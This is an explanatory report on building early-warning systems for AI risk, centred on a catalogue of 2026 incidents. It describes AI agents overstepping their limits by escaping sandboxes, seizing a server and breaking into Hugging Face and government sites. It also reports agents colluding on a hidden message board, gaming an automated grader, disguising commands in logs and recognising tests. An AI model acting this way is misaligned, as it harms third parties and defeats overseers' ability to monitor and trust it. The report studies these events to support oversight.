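# Early-warning systems for AI risk: combining weak signals and deciding before the evidence is complete

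## What is an early-warning system for AI risk meant to do?

An early-warning system collects signs of danger, interprets them together, and warns someone able to act in time. Governments run such systems for storms, epidemics and missile launches, and in 2026 several American security specialists proposed building one for artificial intelligence. The most specific plan came from Jen Easterly, who led the US government's cyber-defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), from 2021 to 2025. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, published in the Oman Observer on 25 August 2026, she called for an AI risks council, a weekly meeting where AI developers and security officials would pool faint signs of danger, imagine what they could mean together, and force decisions before the evidence was complete.

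She wrote after a summer in which some of the most advanced AI systems had taken actions their makers did not intend. OpenAI's agents, for example, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. She also makes an older complaint, that institutions take warning signs seriously only after a disaster has shown what they meant. Her examples are the 9/11 attacks, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown. Others had similar ideas. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, had applied to AI the intelligence agencies' practice of "indications and warning", which means deciding in advance which signs to watch for. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, had argued in July for an AI threat fusion center, an office where separate agencies would pool what they know.

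The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. Some keep their models proprietary, on their own servers, and sell access. Others release open-weight models by publishing the models' numerical parameters, which anyone can then download, run and alter. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or command line, to work through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Before releasing a new model, developers run evaluations to test what it can do and how it behaves. For instance, they might set an agent to break into a practice network. Government testers in the United States take part by agreement. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, asks developers to volunteer up to 30 days of access before they release a model with strong enough cyber capabilities.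 TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands* reports that the government's small testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also planned to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release.

However, AI agents can cause harm before they are released. They often reach the goals people give them in unintended ways, which researchers call reward hacking. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, listed some of the results in Fortune (2026): agents have deleted data that was supposed to be out of bounds, renamed files to mislead human testers, and covered their tracks. She compares AI companies with laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where the work is risky even inside the building. The Hugging Face break-in supports the comparison, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation. Someone monitoring only released products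 would not have detected the break-in before Hugging Face did.

### The AI risks council

The federal government would convene the council every week. Its members would be the government's top intelligence and security officials and technical leaders from the American frontier developers. Easterly gives Anthropic and OpenAI as examples but doesn't say which other companies would take part or who would chair the council.

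The members would examine incidents, newly discovered capabilities and near misses, which are events that could easily have done serious harm but did not. Easterly wants them to look at both open-weight and proprietary models, and at intelligence about what developers in China and elsewhere can do. The foreign material is one reason to include intelligence officials, since American companies cannot report on what their Chinese rivals have found. It also addresses a concern Easterly raised in *Guardrails Aren't Optional*, a separate post about Hugging Face, where she wrote that safeguards at a handful of American companies would not be enough while powerful Chinese open-weight models spread.

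The members would use this to identify "the most dangerous plausible story" that fits the signals and decide what they should do now if it were true. They would then write a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the main gaps in what the government knows, and concrete steps to reduce the risks.

The question concerns the most *dangerous* plausible story, but the assessment concerns the most *plausible* scenarios, and this small mismatch matters in practice. In another incident Easterly cites, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used fabricated identities to get a person to run it. The likeliest story might be a careless test set-up, which engineers can fix in a week. A more dangerous story, still plausible, is that agents now deceive strangers whenever deception helps with a task, and that developers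 notice only some of the cases. A council that recorded only the first story would overlook the danger it is meant to consider, while one that recorded only the second would repeatedly alarm the White House. Easterly's requirement to record evidence on both sides guards against both errors. But she never says how probable a story has to be to count as plausible, and most disagreements inside such a council would probably be about that threshold.

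The assessment would go to a single senior White House official, accountable for what happens next. Under Easterly's proposal, this official could order additional government testing, convene an emergency response, and take the gravest risks to the president. She says earlier cooperation lacked this "cadence and consequence", by which she means the weekly meeting and a named person who has to decide something or answer for not deciding.

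Her list of powers does not include ordering a company to stop a training run, withdraw a model or hand over its records. If the council concluded that a model was dangerous and its developer disagreed, the official could test the model further (assuming access), prepare for an emergency and tell the president. The council's weekly meeting is better suited to signs that accumulate over weeks or months, when no single event would prompt a call, than to an intrusion already under way. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, and by then Hugging Face's staff had had to deal with it themselves.

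### What Easterly claims, and what she concedes

Easterly says that none of this needs a new agency, a new statute or a wholesale reorganisation of government. She had already built a version of it at CISA, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and concluded from that experience that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government convenes them with purpose. A president could start the meetings next week, but companies would attend and share information only voluntarily.

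Existing agencies may not be able to do this work. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's own expertise, starting now. The condition of the testing office supports this. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials hired and then fired one director within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the office has stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An official with the power to order more government testing needs competent people to carry it out, so Easterly may be right that her council requires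 no new agency but too optimistic about the agencies it would rely on.

Part of Easterly's design has gained a rough equivalent since she wrote. In October President Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton heads a new Super Intelligence Force, named for the president's preferred term for AI. His duties include developing plans for responding to "SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Planning a response is the last stage of a warning system, and somebody still has to supply the warnings. The arrangement has also exposed a difficulty with sending everything to one political office. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the testing office's staff to report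 informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others expect the testing office to gain prominence and perhaps money. The same hopes and fears apply to the single recipient in Easterly's design.

She concedes that not every warning warrants drastic action, that none of the summer's incidents led to consequential harm, and that her collaborative at CISA was imperfect and hard to run. Her argument depends only on the claim that if the worst outcomes are preventable, the moment to prevent them will come before the evidence is complete. She does not ask the reader to believe that catastrophe is inevitable, or even likely.

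A government that always waits for proof of a danger will sometimes wait too long. But knowing this doesn't help officials decide which of this week's twenty anomalies deserves an emergency meeting, because a real danger can look exactly like a false alarm until the evidence is complete. To decide, they need a way to talk about doubtful evidence and the different ways of being wrong.

### Signals, noise and mistakes

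Easterly wants the council to assemble "weak signals". A weak signal is a sign that suggests a danger is somewhat more likely but is ambiguous on its own. The term comes from business strategy, and Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, traces it to Igor Ansoff's 1975 work on strategic surprise and his interest in early, incomplete signs of change. Later writers shifted the emphasis from the sign to the people looking at it. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) studied the filters that can lead an organisation to miss a signal, or to notice it and do nothing, when it conflicts with the organisation's assumptions or routines. Hiltunen (2008) stressed that a weak signal needs interpretation and attention before an institution will recognise it. A signal can therefore be weak because the evidence is thin, or because the evidence is fairly good but unwelcome.

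Noise is information that looks like a sign of danger but is unrelated to it. Efforts to separate signals from noise in AI are at an early stage. In February, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack drew on novel AI capabilities or on conventional methods (CNAS, 2026). Easterly has given a reason to expect this to get harder, telling Axios that the long-expected AI-enabled cyberattack would more likely be "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics" than a dramatic new kind of exploit. If she is right, the first signs of it will resemble ordinary crime and be mixed in with it.

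Uncertain evidence can lead to a false alarm, which warns of a danger that isn't there, or a miss, where a real danger gets no warning. Unless a council gets better evidence or makes better use of what it has, it can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. If it warns on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms.

In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, the columnist Thomas Friedman says he would rather be remembered as the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came than as someone the wolf ate. That is sensible as a choice between two single outcomes, but the fable is about repetition. Nobody comes when the wolf appears because the boy has raised false alarms before. A weekly council would issue some fifty assessments a year and would have to keep its audience's trust through the weeks when nothing followed. Some of that audience would start out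 sceptical. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, reported in September that many computer scientists thought the current warnings overinflated. Easterly accepts that some warnings will not merit drastic action, but she does not say how many false alarms she would tolerate to avoid one miss.

Near misses are hard to interpret because people can read the same event in opposite ways. Easterly thinks the summer's incidents are easy to dismiss precisely because they caused no serious harm. But the lack of harm also reflects the defences. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and Easterly's own post gave both companies credit for disclosing it. People who want reassurance will say the safeguards worked, while people inclined to worry will ask how much was luck, and whether a slightly more capable agent or a slightly less alert target would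 have changed the outcome. To settle the question, an investigator has to find out how many more things would have had to go wrong before serious harm followed.

### Five steps, and how each can fail

Any early-warning system has to collect signs, combine them, interpret them, warn somebody, and get that person to act. Psychologists who study pilots and other operators use a similar sequence. Yuan cites Endsley's 1995 work, in which expert performance consists of perceiving the relevant cues, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An institution has more to do than a pilot, because the person who notices a sign usually doesn't know the person who can act on it.

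The system works only if all five steps work, so modest weaknesses compound. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the system would succeed for about 59 per cent of real dangers (0.9 to the fifth power). If combining and interpreting became perfect and the other three steps stayed the same, the figure would rise to about 73 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a warning system can be mediocre even if it combines and interprets signals very well.

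**Collecting** fails when nobody notices a sign, or when those who notice it keep it to themselves. In July CNAS (2026) wrote that the incidents policymakers and the public see may be only "the tip of the iceberg", and asked for better flows of information to the government. TechTarget reported that some large technology firms hesitated to share sensitive information when the White House's cyber office approached them with questions about AI and security. Lack of time is another cause. *Cultivating Cassandras*, an earlier call in The Pennsylvania Gazette for a US government office devoted to forecasting and warning, observes that the typical decision-maker has a demanding job and little time to search for additional problems. Government departments mostly set up an office for a problem after somebody has discovered it. The article's exception is the Epidemic Intelligence Service, whose "disease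 detectives" look for new outbreaks. Easterly's council would be closer to the usual pattern, since its members would discuss the signs brought to them and nobody would have the job of searching for others.

An early-warning system has to combine weak signals, and it can't do that if each organization sees only its own. Under the June executive order, the NSA and CISA measure models' cyber capabilities in classified settings, while the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. Developers hold the records of what their agents did. A strange result from one of these sources may mean little until somebody compares it with the others. Hersman would give that job to a fusion center, and Easterly to her council. Pooling reports can also mislead, because three agencies may repeat a single original report and a careless reader will count it three times.

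**Interpreting** is the step Easterly cares about most. She describes its failure in the 9/11 Commission's words, as a failure of imagination, and asks for the most dangerous story in order to prevent it. Interpreting is hardest when an event has no precedent. *Looking for Trouble*, an opinion piece from Singapore's Civil Service College, follows the organisational theorist Karl Weick in arguing that people understand the significance of weak signals only in hindsight. It compares using computational models to find these signals to driving by the rear-view mirror, because a model built from past crises has nothing to match against the first case of a new kind. If Weick is right without exception, no council could succeed. On a milder and more useful reading, a council cannot expect to recognise the true story, but it can keep several stories open and note what it would expect to see next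 if each were true. A council can also believe a story too readily. If officials ask clever people for an alarming story every week, they will get one, and a vivid story can be more convincing than its evidence justifies.

A warning fails if it is late or vague, or if it goes to someone without the authority to act on it. How early it must arrive depends on the danger. Lawfare contrasts biological threats with Mythos, an Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities were hazardous enough that the company held back its release. Defenders might have needed only a few weeks' notice of Mythos, but vaccines and stockpiles against a biological threat take far longer to prepare. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, or advanced chips have left the country, policymakers may be unable to fix the problem, so the warning has to come beforehand.

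On 22 June, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that AI models capable of serious cyber exploitation were months away from broad availability. According to The Cipher Brief, the agencies conceded that their main remedy, patching faster and controlling who has access to what, was a familiar one. The warning was at least public, so hospitals and water companies could read it. Easterly's weekly assessment would be classified, and she does not list such operators among the members, so they would learn of a danger only if the White House official decided to tell them.

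**Acting** can fail even when everything else has gone well. Harford (2020), in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, recounts that New Orleans had a clear warning eleven months before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. The predictions were right in detail: residents could not or would not leave, the levees gave way in more than 50 places, and the Superdome made an inadequate shelter. The authorities had understood the risk but had not moved fast enough. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, think inaction is the most likely result when a warning is credible but its timing is uncertain.

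A shortage of moderate options makes inaction even more likely. For 18 days in June, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) uses this episode to argue for options between those extremes. A few weeks later, a member of Congress asked for another way to stop AI systems outright, in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). An official who can only order a shutdown or do nothing will usually do nothing about a weak signal, and may be right to. Easterly's additional testing is valuable because it gives officials a moderate option. It takes few resources, can be defended even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and produces evidence for the following week.

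In her post on Hugging Face, Easterly went further than in her essay, writing that the greatest risk may no longer be a failure of imagination but a failure to act on what imagination and experience already suggest. If she is right, the steps to worry about are the last two, where her council depends most on the people above it. The strongest power she gives the White House official is to take a danger to the president. Sanger and Volz reported that when President Trump was asked in September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said he had none and that he was concerned about the position the country would be in if it did not win the race for AI.

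## What warning signs did AI systems give in 2026, and how quickly were they noticed?

The clearest warning signs of 2026 were control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits without being told to. Developers mostly learned of them late. OpenAI caught one agent within minutes, but Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into outside systems.

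The table lists the main cases in the order they began. "By" marks the latest possible date where the exact date is uncertain.

| When it happened | What happened | When the developer noticed | When others learned of it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a cyber test | By September | September (public) | Anthropic, in a widened search of old records |
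| April to July | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during cyber tests | Late July | 30 July (public) | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| May and August | An Anthropic model submitted 20 US visa applications | Late September | 8 October (State Department) | Anthropic |
| June | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal | By September | By September (public apology) | Unclear |
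| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | 19 July (odd activity), 20 July (the link to Hugging Face) | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (public) | Hugging Face found the intrusion, OpenAI its source |
| 18 July | A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | Late September | Week of 9 October (police) | Anthropic |
| July or August | A Meta agent left its test environment and reached an outside organisation | By September | By 20 September (public) | Unclear; Meta disclosed it |
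| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Within minutes | Late September (public) | OpenAI |
| 20 October | About 40 agents, reportedly running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI | By 16 November | Epoch AI noticed for itself | Epoch AI |

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Break-ins by Anthropic's models stayed hidden longest. PBS reported that the company began searching its records only because of OpenAI's disclosure. It found three break-ins in more than 141,000 evaluation runs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates them to between April and July, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for at least eleven weeks. The search also missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic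 found a fourth break-in, from January, when it widened the search. The public learned of it at least seven months after it happened.

The visa applications and the police tip went through public web forms and involved no hacking. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that one application dated from May and nineteen from August. The May application therefore went undiscovered for about four months, and Anthropic took another week or two to tell the State Department. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*, Philadelphia police heard about the false tip more than eleven weeks after receiving it and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had instructed the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms.

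The false homicide tip and the visa applications did little harm, which is partly why nobody noticed them. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that the police website had flagged the tip as spam and that officials never processed the visa applications because they were incomplete. People who aren't harmed don't complain, which leaves only the developer to find the event. Anthropic's search in July covered cybersecurity evaluations. The false tip was twelve days old when the company published the results, and it went undiscovered for about two more months.

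Live monitoring is much faster, but detecting an agent does not always stop it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected the agent within minutes, but that nothing stopped the training run automatically and it continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegation.

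The most serious target was in Australia. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. Australia opened a forensic investigation. The Indian Express calls it the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

This list covers only a small part of what happened. California says OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported 27. Most of the 80 may not have been successful attacks. The Decoder noted that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more across all the major companies. Anthropic has not given a comparable count. Rep. Casar's office complained that the company, when asked, did not say how often its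 internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, or whether it had told anyone.

A rate of incidents would be more useful than a list, since a list grows whenever people look harder. The UK AI Security Institute has supplied one of the few rates available. In its study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8 per cent (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). Repeating such a study on each new model, under the same conditions, would show whether agents are becoming harder to control, which the number of press reports can't show.

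### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to anticipate the Hugging Face attack, and it has published the dates. Its agents worked in sandboxes, environments without open internet access, and fetched software from a shared internal server. OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent that could not finish its task offline tried and failed to reach the internet through that server. Within days, other agents were leaving one another notes there, which grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. Around then an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

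On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut the server down, closed the security holes they had found and told the manufacturer. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a different route. According to Hugging Face's own timeline, which Dubach summarises, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July.

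Forty-three days passed between the first internal sighting and the escape in July, and 55 passed before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company "missed and failed to act on", and it did both. A team noticed the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp that it existed or why it mattered. Responders knew about the June sign but judged it tolerable. In July they acted quickly to repair the server, but nobody seems to have asked what agents that had gone to such lengths would do after the repair.

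These signs were harder to recognize at the time than they seem in hindsight. An agent that probes its test network during a hacking test is behaving much as its testers would expect, and the responders had other alerts to handle. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. I think the June decision was defensible at the time, but the July one is harder to defend because the agents had already taken control of a server and the same kind of test was about to restart.

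Waiting also made the danger worse. Developers train agents by rewarding success, so a developer that overlooks a bad habit in training may be rewarding it. The agents that opened the new message board on 8 July had trained while the earlier board and the internet access were still available. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

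OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attack by comparing their findings. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Then OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

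### What METR found

METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program, but some of those weaknesses can't be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

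The two investigations differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues at METR point out that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They say the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, because the agents wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had not earned. If they are right, this was worse than stealing an answer key, because hundreds of agents were cooperating to deceive the system that checked their work. OpenAI says it saw little sign of agents trying to fool human reviewers.

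METR's team and OpenAI also appear to disagree about the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR's team evaluated, agents had in places disguised which command they were running, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two teams may mean different records. This is worth checking because nearly everything known about these incidents comes from transcripts.

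METR's investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their scope excluded OpenAI's response and the earlier events in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of most of what happened in May and June.

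### Other kinds of signal

A control incident shows what an agent did once, in one setting, while capability evaluations show what a model can do, ideally before anyone is hurt. Breaking into a practice network is strong evidence that a model has that ability, but failing to break in is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better set-up or more time might have changed the result. To find the upper limit of its agents' abilities, OpenAI therefore gave them far more time to reason than customers get and switched off some safeguards, which made the test both more informative and more dangerous.

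Other evaluations test what a model is willing to do. In February, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some settings where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The company rated the risk from its models' own actions as low but not negligible. Such ratings depend on what the assessors thought to examine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later discovered its safety filters for biological weapons had been off for those conversations, and raised its February risk rating from very low to low. The February assessment had not considered the platforms where the conversations took place.

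Trend measurements track a quantity over time and can show a danger growing while each case still looks trivial, though whether they do depends largely on what people count. In the same OpenAI training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind, such as passing data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply. Someone watching only the overall rate would have missed this rise. OpenAI plotted these trends after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

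Anthropic (2026) described cases of AI misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to estimate how much speed, scale and depth the attackers had gained from AI. These cases provide real-world evidence that evaluations can't. But a company sees only its own customers, catches only some of the offenders and publishes the cases it finds notable, so the report doesn't show how common such misuse is. No developer can monitor what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

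Warnings also came from staff. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and said that some of his colleagues believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade (Associated Press, 2026). Employees may know about things that no evaluation has covered, as the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May did. A resignation letter like Coxon's is harder to use. It shows that an informed person is frightened, but a council would need to know what he had seen and whether his colleagues reached their view independently. A specific tip is more useful, such as the one from an outsider in April that led Anthropic to confirm another failure on its contractor platforms.

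### Tests that a model can recognise

An evaluation predicts behaviour only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. By October 2025, Anthropic doubted this about some of its own tests. In an explanation quoted by Willison, it gave this doubt as its reason for withholding full results on how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in staged scenarios that included a chance to attempt murder. The model had repeatedly remarked in all three core scenarios that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic assumed that it often recognised the test without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. Nine months later, the same model sent the false tip to Philadelphia police, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

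A model that recognises tests can make its misbehaviour look much rarer than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real situations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in about 1 per cent of runs, or 3 cases in 300, instead of the 30 they would see if the model recognised none of the tests. This makes good results much less informative, and companies rely on those when they release a model. Bad results are still mostly informative, because the model misbehaved anyway.

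An agent may also wrongly believe that nothing around it is real, and so do things it would otherwise avoid. In one of Anthropic's breaches, during an evaluation run with the security contractor Irregular, the fictional target had the same domain name as a real company, according to AI Incident Database's *Claude*. An agent could have attacked that company believing it was part of the exercise.

Judging by METR's 7 per cent figure, some agents were planning around the grader by the summer of 2026. Monitoring their written reasoning can partly remedy this. OpenAI found its models "highly explicit" there about their attempts to deceive, so a monitor can catch deception that a test score conceals, but only while models keep writing down what they are doing.

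### Precursors, or faulty tests?

The milder reading of 2026 is that companies ran badly built tests and were embarrassed by the results, in which case the remedy is better engineering. Anthropic attributed its three break-ins to misconfigured environments. OpenAI gave exceptionally persistent agents impossible tasks with reduced safeguards, and calls what followed a rare and unexpected combination of circumstances. It later found that using the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic said the web-form cases and similar ones had "minimal real-world impact".

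Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, which is hard to blame on a misconfigured network. Agents found a new way out within days of the fixes in early July, and another agent got out on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. Impossible tasks are also hard to avoid. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved as intended, and customers will certainly give agents tasks that can't be done. OpenAI itself has called the July attack a "warning shot".

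In an October experiment, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents looked for administrators' passwords on Epoch AI's website and posed as its staff. When the researchers switched them to a copy of the site, some noticed and went back to the real one. The behaviour resembles that of OpenAI's agents, though the model apparently came from another company. However, the instructions were extreme, and Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved.

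Faulty tests explain how the agents got out but not why so many carried on afterwards, and on that point the worrying interpretation is stronger. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that today's agents will sometimes knowingly overstep their limits to finish a task. There is much less evidence that they pursue aims of their own, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind the worst incidents, which would help settle whether agents have such aims.

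The hundredfold reduction is the best reason for calm, but it comes from a single test in OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. The number of agents also matters. If safeguards cut the share of agents that attack something they shouldn't from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a million agents would still carry out a hundred attacks.

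## Do reports of these events reach anyone who can put them together?

No single office receives all of these reports. A developer whose agent has broken into another company may owe a report to California or the European Union. Two American agencies also invite developers to report, and the White House demands disclosure but has no settled procedure or stated penalty. The binding American rules focus on death, injury and catastrophe, so they did not require developers to report most of the year's control incidents.

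### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and state bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this approach as a response to the dilemma that regulating early may entrench bad policy, while regulating late leaves people exposed. The law is meant to generate evidence in the meantime, so gaps in its reporting rules undermine that purpose.

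New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it only has to meet the Act's vaguer requirement.

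| Regime | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses? | Training and testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model parameters or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; a public-safety authority in urgent cases | No | Yes, but only if the event meets the same strict test |
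| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | No | As in California |
| EU, AI Act and code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as background to a serious incident | Not ruled out |
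| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incidents | None (voluntary) | The federal testing office and the NSA | Yes | Yes, its main subject |
| Australia (planned) | "Incidents", not yet defined | "Rapidly" | The Australian government | Undecided | Undecided |

The Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on these definitions. California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and this one did neither. The state also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting the deception criterion, since METR's investigators found them cooperating to mislead an automated grader during a test of hacking. But the developer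 is the first to judge whether that made a catastrophe materially more likely. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The state got its count of more than 80 incidents by investigating the company.

OpenAI notified the EU. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, and gives signatories five days to make a first report. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Another company with the same weakness in its test environment could read about it only because OpenAI and METR published their findings.

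Shorter deadlines would help only partly, because the clock generally starts when the developer discovers the event. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga wrote that Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false police tip and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of its break-in. New York's 72-hour limit would not have made Anthropic notice the tip any sooner. It could have sped up Anthropic's report of the visa applications, but an incomplete form injures nobody, so New York's law does not cover it either.

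Australia plans a broader duty. On 10 November its government said it would legislate safety and security obligations for every frontier developer operating there, with a new regulator and significant penalties. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has not yet defined "frontier developer", "incident" or "rapidly". A review of the OpenAI break-in at the health-data portal recommended considering time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The government accepted the recommendations, so the eventual law may cover events in which no data leaks.

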